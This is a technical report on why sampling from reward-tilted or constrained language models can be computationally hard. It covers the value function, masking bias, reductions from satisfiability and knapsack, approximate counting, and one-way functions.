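# The computational hardness of sampling from reward-tilted language models

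## Reward-tilted language models and what it means to sample from them

A reward-tilted language model is a probability distribution over responses, built from a language model and a reward function that assigns each response a number. Tilting multiplies each response's probability under the language model by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This shifts probability from low-reward responses to high-reward ones. If two responses have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

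Several practical problems take this form. Developers who fine-tune a chatbot on human ratings usually optimise an objective whose exact solution is a tilted distribution. A programmer who needs a model's output to be valid JSON, a common data format, wants a sample from the model conditional on validity, which is a tilt that removes every invalid text. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call the general task test-time alignment, which means sampling from the tilted distribution when a prompt arrives, without changing the model's weights. Running the model takes little compute, and scoring one finished response often does too, but in some cases no efficient algorithm can sample from the tilted distribution.

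### The tilted distribution

An autoregressive language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We fix a prompt and omit it from the notation. A response y consists of H tokens. For any prefix s (an unfinished response), the base model π_ref gives a probability π_ref(a | s) to each possible next token a. The probability of a complete response, π_ref(y), is the product of its next-token probabilities. It is therefore easy to draw a response from π_ref and to compute π_ref(y) for a given y.

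Now add a reward r(y) on complete responses and a temperature β > 0. The tilt function is τ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), and the tilted distribution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · τ(y) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y′) · τ(y′) over all complete responses y′.

Z is the normalising constant. The temperature β sets the strength of the tilt. If one response's reward exceeds another's by β, the tilt multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e, about 2.72. A very large β leaves the base model almost unchanged, and a very small β puts nearly all the probability on the responses with the highest reward.

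The exponential may look arbitrary, but it falls out of an objective that people already use. Suppose a developer may choose any distribution π over responses and wants high expected reward without straying far from the base model. A standard way to write this down is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π || π_ref),

where the KL divergence KL(π || π_ref) is the mean under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Put both terms under one expectation and J(π) becomes β times the mean under π of log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)). The numerator inside the logarithm is Z · π*(y), by definition. Hence

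J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π || π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique optimum, and its score is β · log Z. By the same identity, a sampler with output distribution π scores exactly β · KL(π || π*) below the optimum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. They also explain that the KL term matters because without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward response (or on the few that tie), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

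For a hard constraint, τ(y) = 1 if y satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. Then Z is the probability that a response sampled from the base model satisfies the constraint, and π* is the base model conditioned on satisfying it. Conditioning divides the probability of every permitted response by Z, so KL(π* || π_ref) = log(1/Z). If the base model satisfies the constraint one time in a million, the divergence is about 13.8 nats.

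### The next-token rule and the value function

Language models generate from left to right, so the natural plan is to sample π* from left to right as well. That requires the next-token probabilities of π*. To find them, define the value of a prefix as the expected tilt if the base model finishes the response:

V*(s) = Σ π_ref(c | s) · τ(sc), over all continuations c that bring s up to H tokens.

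At the empty prefix V* equals Z, and at a complete response it equals τ(y). Adding up π* over all the responses that begin with s gives the probability of the prefix under the tilted distribution, π*(s) = π_ref(s) · V*(s) / Z. Do the same for the longer prefix sa and divide one by the other:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · V*(sa) / V*(s).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the rule is to multiply the base model's probability for each token by the value of the prefix that token would create, then renormalise.

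This identity appears in several literatures under different names. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls V* the optimal twist function. For hard constraints, *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls it future validity and identifies the reweighting as a Doob h-transform, the standard method in probability theory for conditioning a random process on a future event. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) uses V* for the logarithm of this quantity, but in this report V* always means the expectation itself.

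The sum has too many terms to compute directly. In one experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues use a small model with a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens and responses of 32 tokens. The value of a single first token is a sum over 150,000^31 continuations, or about 10^160 terms. Even simple constraints can cause this problem. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which directly requires a sum over roughly every sequence with that ending.

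For simpler models, dynamic programming can avoid the exponential sum. If the next token depended only on the previous one, all prefixes of equal length with the same last token would share the same probabilities for what follows. For a constraint on the last word, a table with one entry per token and position would then replace the sum. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) notes that this does not apply to neural sequence models, whose state depends on the entire history, so two prefixes with the same last token need not share these probabilities.

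One can estimate V* by sampling some continuations and averaging their tilts, which works tolerably well when success is common. But in an experiment by Nie and colleagues, the base model produced a valid output with probability of about 10^-7, so an average over a thousand continuations would almost always be zero.

The chain rule gives every distribution over strings, including π*, next-token probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that they are easy to compute. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. One of their examples, which they credit to earlier work by Wu, is a string that contains a number followed by its prime factors. A program free to work in any order can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a left-to-right sampler whose only memory is the text it has written has to factor the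 number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for large numbers.

### An example with two bits

Suppose H = 2, the tokens are 0 and 1, and the base model samples each token independently and uniformly. If the response must contain at least one 0, three of the four strings qualify, so Z = 3/4 and the target distribution gives each of the three probability 1/3.

A common shortcut is masking, which forbids the tokens that make success impossible at each step, renormalises the probabilities of the rest, and samples from them. Software that forces model outputs to fit a grammar, such as XGrammar and Outlines, works this way. In the example, both 0 and 1 can start a valid string, so masking allows both and picks each with probability 1/2. At the second step, it allows either token after a 0 but only 0 after a 1.

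| Response | Base model | Tilt | Target π* | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking produces only valid outputs, but it samples them from the wrong distribution. The values after one bit are V*(0) = 1, since any second bit will do, and V*(1) = 1/2, since only half of the continuations succeed. The next-token rule weights the coin flip by these values, which gives first-bit probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the target distribution follows. Masking goes wrong because it in effect replaces both values by 1. The divergence between the target and the base model is KL(π* || π_ref) = ln(4/3), about 0.29 nats.

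This is the length-two case of a proposition in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025). The proposition allows any number of bits and gives the sampler a process verifier (a function that scores unfinished responses), which here returns a yes-or-no answer on whether the prefix can still succeed. Even if the verifier is perfect, redrawing each token until the verifier accepts it produces the masking distribution. This is because the next-token rule depends on how much probability the valid continuations carry, and the verifier indicates only whether one exists.

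At longer lengths the error in this example nearly vanishes, because only the string of all ones is forbidden and the values hardly differ until the end. Other constraints produce much larger errors. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a five-bit grammar that permits 00000 and every string beginning with 1, seventeen strings in all. The target gives 00000 a probability of 1/17. Masking gives it 1/2, because the first bit is 0 half the time and the remaining bits are then forced to be 0.

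Nie and colleagues prove that masking gets a step right exactly when V* is constant over the permitted next tokens. They also measured masking's error on Qwen3-8B using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance between masking and the target reached 0.996 for balanced brackets of length 16 with nesting depth at most 3, and lay between 0.17 and 0.68 for small sets of valid JSON strings. The bracket figure is close to a worst case because it comes from a setting where the base model almost never succeeds unaided. All these languages are small enough to enumerate, which made an exact comparison possible.

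### Exact sampling, approximate sampling and reward maximisation

An exact sampler outputs each response y with probability π*(y). Most results concern approximate samplers, whose output distribution π̂ only has to be close to π*. The choice of distance between the two distributions matters.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If it is 0.01, the probability that a single response passes any given yes-or-no test differs by at most one percentage point between the two. In the two-bit example, masking is at distance 1/6 from the target, and the base model is at distance 1/4.

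KL divergence is a stricter measure of error than total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance. The converse is false, because a sampler that emits a response with probability zero under π* once in a billion draws adds a negligible amount to the total variation distance but makes KL(π̂ || π*) infinite.

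The KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. For the base model in the two-bit example, KL(π* || π_ref) is 0.29 nats, while KL(π_ref || π*) is infinite. Arnon and colleagues measure a sampler's error as KL(π* || π̂), with the target first. Rohatgi and colleagues put the sampler first when they analyse the objective J, because β · KL(π̂ || π*) equals the shortfall derived above.

Reward maximisation, unlike sampling, only requires returning one response with the highest reward. Under a hard constraint, any valid response qualifies. Botta and colleagues study a version of this called constrained generation, in which the response must satisfy the constraint and have positive probability under the base model. They observe that it is easier than sampling from the conditional distribution. Constrained generation may well be enough for someone who needs one correct proof or one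 working program. In the two-bit example, an algorithm that always prints 00 maximises the reward, but its total variation distance from the target is 2/3.

At low temperature, though, a sampler also works as a search algorithm. Suppose the best response has base probability p and every other response has a reward at least g lower. The probability that a draw from π* misses the best response is at most exp(−g/β)/p, which drops below one half once β is smaller than g/ln(2/p). An efficient sampler that works at every temperature would therefore find the best response efficiently even when p is tiny, which suggests that no such sampler exists in general.

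There are reasons to sample even though one good answer often suffices. Korbak and colleagues point out that a full distribution lets a developer measure a model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often of poor quality. Rohatgi and colleagues add that sampling seems to work better with imperfect verifiers. They construct a case in which algorithms designed for maximisation, even when given the exact V*, get less reward than algorithms designed for sampling.

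### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as H² rather than 2^H. Most of the results on tilted sampling also rely on four other concepts.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. Asking whether any string of H bits satisfies a constraint is in NP if the constraint is easy to check on a given string, because a satisfying string serves as the proof. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP. Almost all researchers believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

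#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the counting version, where the question becomes how many strings satisfy the constraint. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since the count reveals whether it is zero, and it can remain hard when finding a solution is trivial. The link to tilting is direct. With a fair-coin base model and a 0/1 tilt, Z is the number of valid strings divided by 2^H, so computing Z exactly is a counting problem.

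Samplers are randomised, so the right standard for them is randomised polynomial time, which allows an algorithm to use random bits and fail with small probability but requires it to run in polynomial time. The class RP contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer with one-sided error, meaning that it never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and answers "yes" at least half the time when the correct answer is "yes". Researchers expect NP-hard problems to lie outside RP as well. A typical hardness proof for sampling shows that a fast sampler would put an NP-hard problem in RP, so the result is conditional on that expectation.

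Such proofs hold even when the base model is known and easy to compute. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) considers models that have short descriptions and whose next-token probabilities can all be computed exactly in polynomial time. Maximising over complete sequences from these models, or conditioning on a property of those sequences, can still be hard.

Query complexity counts the calls an algorithm makes to the base model, the reward or the value function, treating each as a black box and allowing unlimited computation between calls. Lower bounds on queries need no unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP, because they rely only on the algorithm lacking information it has not yet queried. But they apply only to black-box access, so an algorithm that exploits the internal structure of the model or the reward might do better than the bound. Botta and colleagues still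 consider query bounds realistic for language models, because models often behave unpredictably on long and unusual strings, and calls to the model usually account for most of the computation.

### What an algorithm may ask

A query bound means little until the permitted questions are on the table. The main kinds of access are these:

- Complete responses only. Each query starts at the prompt and returns a fresh response from the base model, perhaps with the probabilities of the tokens along the way. Many commercial interfaces offer about this much.
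- Next-token probabilities at a prefix of the algorithm's choosing. Anyone who holds a model's weights has this. Weaker variants return one sampled token, or only the likeliest one.
- The base model's probability for a complete response that the algorithm supplies.
- The reward, or equivalently the tilt, of a complete response.
- The value of a prefix: the exact V*, an approximation V̂ that someone has trained, or a yes-or-no verdict on whether the prefix can still succeed.

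Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, shows that an algorithm limited to complete responses can need exponentially more queries than one that can query chosen prefixes. His test case hides a path of H tokens in the model. Along the path the right token is slightly favoured, and off the path the model is uniform and reveals nothing. An algorithm that must start every query at the prompt learns about the last step only when a random response follows the path all the way there. One that can return to a prefix tests each step in turn. With two tokens, a probability of 2/3 for the favoured one and H = 100, Rege's bounds give at least 9 × 10^16 queries without chosen prefixes and about 10,300 with them, for a success rate of two thirds in both cases. Returning the full next-token distribution at every position of a sampled response does not help the algorithm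 without chosen prefixes, because it still gets no information about the prefixes it doesn't reach.

Papers on tilted sampling give the algorithm different kinds of access, so their bounds can't be compared without checking which queries each paper allows. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) lets the algorithm sample from a model whose parameters it selects and query the reward of a response. Botta and colleagues allow next-token samples at any prefix, with or without a yes-or-no verifier. Rohatgi and colleagues allow next-token samples and probabilities at any prefix, as well as calls to V̂.

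Sampling is easy with exact values, because the next-token rule then produces a perfect sample in H steps. Golowich and colleagues therefore assume only that V̂ equals the true tilt on complete responses and is within a fixed factor of V* on prefixes, for example between half and twice V*.

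## Worst-case hardness by reduction from satisfiability and counting

Researchers prove that tilted sampling is hard by reduction. They take a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently and build a tilted distribution whose typical sample contains the solution, so an efficient sampler would also solve the problem. This establishes worst-case hardness, meaning that no efficient algorithm handles every instance, but it does not show how common the hard instances are.

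The usual starting point is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to its variables makes a Boolean formula true. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". Every known algorithm for SAT needs exponential time on some formulas. SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard.

### The formula in the reward

Let φ be a formula with H variables. The base model writes H independent fair coin flips, so every string has probability 2^-H. Each string encodes an assignment, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The reward r(y) is 1 if y satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't. The temperature is chosen so that 1/β = H ln 2, which gives exp(1/β) = 2^H. The tilt therefore multiplies the weight of each satisfying string by 2^H and leaves the other weights unchanged.

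Suppose k strings satisfy φ. Before normalisation each of them has weight 2^-H · 2^H = 1, so together they weigh k. The other 2^H − k strings weigh 2^-H each, which adds up to 1 − k/2^H. The satisfying strings therefore get a share of

k / (k + 1 − k/2^H)

of the tilted probability, and this is more than 1/2 as soon as k is at least 1. For a small case, let φ be "x₁ and x₃ and not x₂", which only the string 101 satisfies. The tilt is 8, so 101 has weight 1 and the other seven strings weigh 7/8 between them. The tilted probability of 101 is 8/15, or about 53%, against 12.5% under the base model. With 100 variables and a single solution, the base probability of that solution is about 8 × 10^-31, and its tilted probability is still above one half.

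Now suppose an efficient approximate sampler has an output distribution within total variation distance 1/4 of π*. We can run it and check whether the output satisfies φ. If φ is satisfiable, the output satisfies it with probability above 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so three independent runs find a satisfying string with probability above 0.57. If φ is unsatisfiable, no output can pass the check. This procedure is therefore an RP algorithm for SAT. Since SAT is NP-complete, an efficient sampler for all these instances would imply that NP is contained in RP. RP is contained in NP, because the random bits that led to a "yes" serve as a short proof, so the two classes would be equal.

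The argument holds even for a very inaccurate sampler. At a slightly lower temperature, with 1/β = (H + 10) ln 2, the satisfying strings have more than 1024/1025 of the tilted probability whenever there are any. A sampler at distance 0.99 from that target still finds one with probability of about 0.009, so roughly 80 runs are enough to succeed more often than not.

Measuring the error by KL divergence doesn't make the task easier. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most 1/8 nat, in either direction, implies a total variation distance of at most 1/4. Coming close to the maximum of the objective J from the theory of fine-tuning is also hard, because a distribution's shortfall from that maximum is β times a KL divergence. An algorithm whose output distribution always came within β/8 of the maximum would solve SAT.

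The reduction needs a low temperature, but 1/β can be smaller than H ln 2. If φ mentions only n of the H variables, a random string agrees with a given solution on those n bits with probability 2^-n, so 1/β = n ln 2 is enough. When H = n², this equals √H · ln 2. The argument fails at a fixed temperature such as β = 1, because the tilt never exceeds e and rejection sampling is fast.

The algorithm can read all of φ, and the base model generates coin flips, so the difficulty comes only from multiplying the base model's probabilities by the reward weights and renormalising.

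### A hard constraint

The soft tilt is technically convenient because π* exists for every formula. Conditioning on φ being true leaves nothing to sample when φ has no solution. Botta and colleagues require the algorithm to report failure in that case, and they prove hardness for a 0/1 tilt using the knapsack problem. An instance consists of non-negative whole numbers X₁, …, X_H and a target c, and the task is to choose some of the numbers that add up to exactly c. A response of H bits selects X_i when its i-th bit is 1. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the target 17, the valid responses are 0011 and 1101.

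The theorem assumes that the base model gives every string positive probability and that valid responses are easy to recognise. Both assumptions hold here, because the base model is a sequence of coin flips and checking a response takes one addition. Any algorithm that outputs a valid response solves the knapsack instance, so constrained generation is NP-hard even with this simple base model, and so is sampling.

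Knapsack is hard only when the numbers are large. If they are small and the base model samples each bit uniformly, a table can store how many settings of the remaining bits add up to each possible remaining total. These counts give V* exactly in about H · c steps. When the numbers have H digits, the table's size is exponential in H.

The same paper contains another lower bound, which holds because the algorithm lacks information, even though the computation is trivial. The response must contain an even number of ones. The base model chooses the first H − 1 bits uniformly at random, then sets the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix, where it makes the number even. Only one string satisfies the constraint and has nonzero probability under the model, and an algorithm that can only query the model needs on the order of 2^(H−1) queries to find it. The task is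 trivial for an algorithm that is given the secret prefix, whereas knapsack can be hard even for an algorithm that is given the whole instance.

### The formula in the base model

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* shows that sampling can be hard even under simple constraints, by moving the formula out of the reward and into the base model. The model first generates m random bits, which encode an assignment for a formula with m variables. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends the response immediately. Otherwise it generates one of two filler tokens, with probability 1/2 each, and then ends the response. All the next-token probabilities are easy to compute, since they require evaluating the formula only once.

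Now condition on the response having exactly m + 1 tokens, including the end marker. Only satisfying assignments produce that length, so

Z = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m,

and computing Z exactly is #P-hard. The constraint itself is about as undemanding as a constraint can get. Strings of a given length form a regular language, which means that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise them in one pass. That would help if the base model also had bounded memory, but here its behaviour at step m + 1 depends on every earlier bit. The result carries over to demands for an exact number of syllables, because one syllable per token is a special case, and to filling a gap in front of a fixed ending.

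The paper also says that such results explain why language models miss exact syllable counts or produce near-rhymes. This goes further than the proof supports, because the proof needs a base model that evaluates an arbitrary formula, and nothing suggests that a poem with twelve syllables per line encodes one.

The same construction works with no constraint and no outside reward. A response with a satisfying assignment has probability 2^-m. Each non-satisfying assignment splits its probability between two responses, one for each filler token, so each has probability 2^-(m+1). The most likely response shows whether the formula is satisfiable, so finding it is NP-hard. Drawing a random response still takes at most m + 2 steps.

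Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that finding the most likely response is NP-hard even for a much simpler kind of model, in which each next-token probability is a softmax of a weighted sum of products of at most three earlier or current tokens. The proof starts from a graph with H − 2 vertices and uses responses of H tokens, each +1 or −1. The first H − 2 tokens are uniformly random, and each one places a vertex on one of two sides. Let d be the number of edges that cross between the sides minus the number that don't. The next token is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4d)). If that token is +1, the last token is almost certainly +1 too. Otherwise, the last token is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

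Among responses that end in two +1s, a larger d means a higher probability. Any other ending lowers the probability by a factor of at least two. The proof can assume without loss of generality that the graph has an odd number of edges. The best division then has d of at least 1, so the next-to-last token is +1 with probability above 0.98. The most likely response therefore spells out a maximum cut, the division with the most crossing edges, which is NP-hard to find. The model here has only a modest number of weights and no built-in formula checker.

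Huang and colleagues study this problem because some self-improvement methods, which they call sharpening, use a model's own log-probability as the reward, r(y) = log π_ref(y). The tilted distribution is then π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalised. Hardness of maximisation doesn't automatically carry over to sampling at a given temperature, but sampling from the tilted formula-checking model is also hard when 1/β = m. A satisfying response is twice as likely as a non-satisfying one under π_ref, so it is 2^(m+1) times as likely after tilting. If the formula has a solution, there are fewer than 2^(m+1) non-satisfying responses, so one satisfying response is more likely than all of them together, and the argument for the SAT tilt applies again. Sampling from a sharpened model is therefore hard in the worst case, even to within total variation distance 1/4.

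A similar difficulty arises in ordinary tokenisation. A model with the tokens "a", "bc", "ab" and "c" can write the text "abc" as "a" + "bc" or as "ab" + "c", and it gives each a probability. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that finding the most likely tokenisation of a given text is NP-complete. The proof uses a text that repeats "abc" once for each variable of a formula, so that the tokenisation of each copy encodes the variable's truth value.

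Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, use a base model whose responses consist of an instance of an NP-hard problem followed by a candidate solution. The constraint keeps only the responses whose solution is correct. If P ≠ NP, no autoregressive model with polynomial-time next-token probabilities matches π* exactly. Such a model would decide the NP-hard problem in polynomial time, because the product of its next-token probabilities along the text of an instance would be positive exactly when the instance has a solution. P ≠ NP is a weaker assumption than the one behind the SAT reduction, but the theorem only excludes an exact match. A model that is wrong on instances that rarely appear could still be close to π* in total variation distance.

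### When the normalising constant is hard but sampling is easy

*Hidden Biases* states that exact sampling under its length constraint requires computing sums that are #P-hard. Sampling is not always hard when Z is #P-hard to compute. It is hard in this construction, more simply, because every sample is a satisfying assignment.

The counterexample comes from formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an "or" of clauses, and each clause is an "and" of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. It is easy to satisfy, since one can pick any clause that doesn't contradict itself and set its variables to make it true. Counting its solutions exactly is still #P-hard. SAT remains NP-complete for formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), where "and" and "or" are swapped, and the negation of a CNF formula is a DNF formula. Subtracting the number of solutions of the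 negation from 2^H therefore gives the number of solutions of the CNF formula.

Rubinfeld and Ince (2006), in *Randomness and Computation, Lecture 8*, describe a sampler that draws a solution of a DNF formula over H variables exactly uniformly. Let S_i be the set of assignments that satisfy clause i. Its size is easy to compute because a consistent clause with j distinct variables has 2^(H−j) satisfying assignments.

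1. Pick clause i with probability |S_i| divided by the sum of all the |S_j|.
2. Set the variables in that clause as it requires, and flip fair coins for the rest.
3. Count the clauses that the resulting assignment satisfies. If the count is ℓ, output the assignment with probability 1/ℓ, and otherwise start again.

An assignment that satisfies ℓ clauses can arise in ℓ ways, so the first two steps produce it with probability ℓ/Σ|S_j|. The third step corrects this bias by keeping the assignment with probability 1/ℓ, so each round returns every solution with the same probability, 1/Σ|S_j|. With m clauses, ℓ is at most m, so a round succeeds with probability at least 1/m and the expected number of rounds is at most m.

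In the formula "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃", the first clause has two satisfying assignments, 110 and 111, and the second has four, 001, 011, 101 and 111. These six assignments include only five distinct solutions, because 111 satisfies both clauses. The first two steps produce 111 with probability 1/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. The coin flip halves the probability of 111 to 1/6, so all five solutions are equally likely. A round succeeds with probability 5/6, so the sampler needs 1.2 rounds on average.

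If the base model of *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* encodes a DNF formula, the next-token probabilities are still easy to compute, the constraint still has a fixed length, and Z is still #P-hard. But anyone who can read the formula can sample exactly from the conditional distribution by running the clause-picking algorithm and adding the end marker. The paper's claim that exact sampling requires the hard sums is therefore too broad.

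The paper also has a narrower claim, about samplers that work from left to right by computing renormalised next-token probabilities exactly, and that one holds up. The exact next-token probabilities of π* along a response y multiply to π*(y), and from the definition of π*,

Z = π_ref(y) · τ(y) / π*(y).

An algorithm that computes the next-token probabilities of π* exactly also computes Z. For DNF formulas, this makes those probabilities #P-hard to compute exactly, even though π* is easy to sample from. The clause-picking sampler avoids this difficulty because it fills in the variables in an order that depends on the chosen clause and never computes V*.

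### Approximate counting, approximate sampling and the value function

The clause-picking sampler also gives a good estimate of the number of solutions without computing it exactly. In the example, a round succeeds with probability 5/6, and multiplying this by the total size of six gives the five solutions. For m clauses the success rate is at least 1/m, so a moderate number of trial rounds estimates it well. Exact counting can thus be much harder than approximate counting, as Rubinfeld and Dour (2026) show in a comparison in *Randomness and Computation, Lecture 11*. "Easy" here means polynomial time, with randomness allowed for approximate counting.

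| What to count | Is there a solution? | Exact count | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions of a CNF formula | NP-complete | #P-complete | NP-hard |
| Solutions of a DNF formula | Easy | #P-complete | Easy |
| Perfect matchings of a bipartite graph | Easy | #P-complete | Easy |
| Spanning trees of a graph | Easy | Easy | Easy |

Every entry in the CNF row is hard because a count that is correct to within any fixed factor must be zero for an unsatisfiable formula and positive for a satisfiable one, so an approximate counter would decide SAT.

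Approximate counting is relevant to sampling because an efficient algorithm for either gives an efficient algorithm for the other when the problem is self-reducible, as Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) showed in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*. Here, an approximate counter returns an answer within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, with probability at least 3/4, in time polynomial in the size of the instance and in 1/ε. A problem is self-reducible if one can solve an instance by combining the answers to smaller instances of the same problem. Counting a formula's satisfying assignments is self-reducible because setting the first variable to true or to false leaves two smaller formulas, whose counts add up to the original count.

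A sampler can use an approximate counter to fix the variables one at a time. At each step, it estimates how many solutions remain if the next variable is true and how many if it is false, then picks a value with probability proportional to its estimate. Errors compound over the H steps, but a relative error of about ε/(2H) in each estimate keeps the overall distortion to about ε, and the counter can reach that accuracy in polynomial time.

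An algorithm can count solutions by sampling them. It draws many solutions, finds the more common value of the first variable, and records the fraction of samples with that value. It then fixes the variable to that value and repeats with the smaller formula. Each recorded fraction is at least about one half, so its relative error is easy to control. After H steps one solution remains, and the estimated count is 1 divided by the product of the fractions. Each step takes on the order of H²/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the two-bit example with at least one 0, two thirds of the samples begin with 0, and half of those continue with 0. The product is 1/3, which gives the correct count of three valid strings.

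Lecture notes from Georgia Tech describe how exact and approximate counting and sampling relate. An exact counter yields an exact sampler, but the converse does not hold, since it would make exact counting easy for DNF formulas. Lecture notes from the University of Washington define approximate sampling for arbitrary non-negative weights, not just uniform distributions, so the definition covers soft tilts.

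For a tilted language model, V* takes the place of the count. Choosing the next variable's value in proportion to the estimated counts is the next-token rule with an approximate value function. Golowich and colleagues point out that sampling from π* using a V̂ accurate to within a fixed factor is the same problem as turning an approximate counter into a sampler. The basic method above needs more accurate estimates, but a random walk that Jerrum and Sinclair published in 1989, which can undo earlier choices, tolerates constant-factor errors.

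Conversely, an efficient sampler for π* that also works after any prefix can be used to estimate V* with polynomial overhead. At each step, we draw samples, fix the most common next token, and record the fraction of samples with that token, continuing until the response y is complete. The product of these fractions estimates π*(y), and the formula Z = π_ref(y) · τ(y)/π*(y) turns it into an estimate of Z, which is V* at the empty prefix. Starting from a prefix s gives an estimate of V*(s) in the same way. Finding a cleverer sampler of this kind therefore doesn't avoid the problem of estimating V*. The overhead may be large in practice, since with a big vocabulary even the most common next token can be rare.

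The estimate requires a sampler that works after any prefix, a condition analogous to self-reducibility. A sampler for all base models and tilt functions meets it automatically, because a prompt followed by a prefix is a longer prompt. A sampler built for one prompt, or for one special family of tilts, may fail to meet it. Its samples would still show which first tokens are common, but after a few steps too few of them would share the chosen prefix to continue the estimate.

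In the original SAT reduction, V* at the empty prefix is 1 + (2^H − 1) · k/2^H, where k is again the number of solutions. This equals 1 if φ has no solution and is at least 2 − 2^-H otherwise. For H of at least 5, estimating it to within a factor of 1.4 is therefore enough to decide whether φ is satisfiable. Unless NP = RP, no efficient V̂ is that accurate for every formula.

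## Hardness on typical instances and limits on any trained model

Cryptography weakens two arguments a practitioner could make for setting aside NP-hardness, which concerns only the worst instances. The first is that hard formulas may be so rare that a sampler works on nearly everything people want from it. The second is that training, which already takes a lot of computation and happens once, could do the difficult work in advance and leave a model that samples quickly. Cryptography relies on problems that are hard on almost every instance, which weakens the first argument, and that stay hard even for an attacker who has had years to prepare, which weakens the second.

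### Conditioning on the output of a one-way function

A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Suppose an efficient algorithm is given f(s), where s is a string of n random bits, and must find a preimage, meaning any string that f maps to f(s). If f is one-way, the algorithm's probability of success eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse polynomial as n grows. A well-known candidate is the multiplication of two large random primes, where inverting means factoring the product.

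Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and assuming that they do is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every efficiently computable function is easy to invert, but P ≠ NP could hold even if hard instances were too rare for cryptography. Few researchers doubt that one-way functions exist, because encryption and digital signatures depend on them.

Suppose a base model writes responses of 2n bits. It first writes n fair coin flips, which form the seed s, and then writes f(s) one bit at a time. Every next-token probability is easy to compute. In the first half, each bit has probability 1/2. In the second half, the model evaluates f on the seed it has written and puts probability 1 on the correct bit. The constraint is that the last n bits equal a target string z. Conditioned on this constraint, the response is uniformly distributed over the strings that consist of a preimage of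 z followed by z.

A draw from π* therefore inverts f at z. Suppose the target is f(x) for a random x, so that it has the same distribution as the base model's own endings. Suppose also that an efficient sampler gets within total variation distance 1/2 of π* on a fraction q of such targets. On those targets it outputs a preimage at least half the time, so it inverts f with overall probability at least q/2. Since f is one-way, q must be smaller than any inverse polynomial, so the sampler fails on nearly all targets. The satisfiability reduction gives no such guarantee, because it does not show whether random formulas are hard. A soft tilt with 1/β = n ln 2 also works, since it gives the preimages more than half of the probability.

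The function can also be part of the reward. In this case the base model outputs n random bits y, and the reward checks whether f(y) = z. Ordinary text can replace the random bits. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that maps any text to 256 random-looking bits. Suppose a user wants a product description whose SHA-256 value begins with 40 zero bits. A laptop can check one description in microseconds, but nobody knows a method much better than trying about 2^40 descriptions, roughly a trillion. The evidence for this hardness is practical experience with one function, not a theorem, but the example doesn't need a specially built language model.

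### The order of the tokens

In the construction above, the model writes the seed s before f(s). If it wrote f(s) first, conditioning on z would be trivial, because one could put z at the start of the response and let the model continue. Kim and colleagues list a required opening among the few constraints for which a neural language model can match the conditioned distribution exactly. But a model that writes f(s) first would have to find a preimage of z to continue, just as a model that writes a number before its prime factors would have to factor the number.

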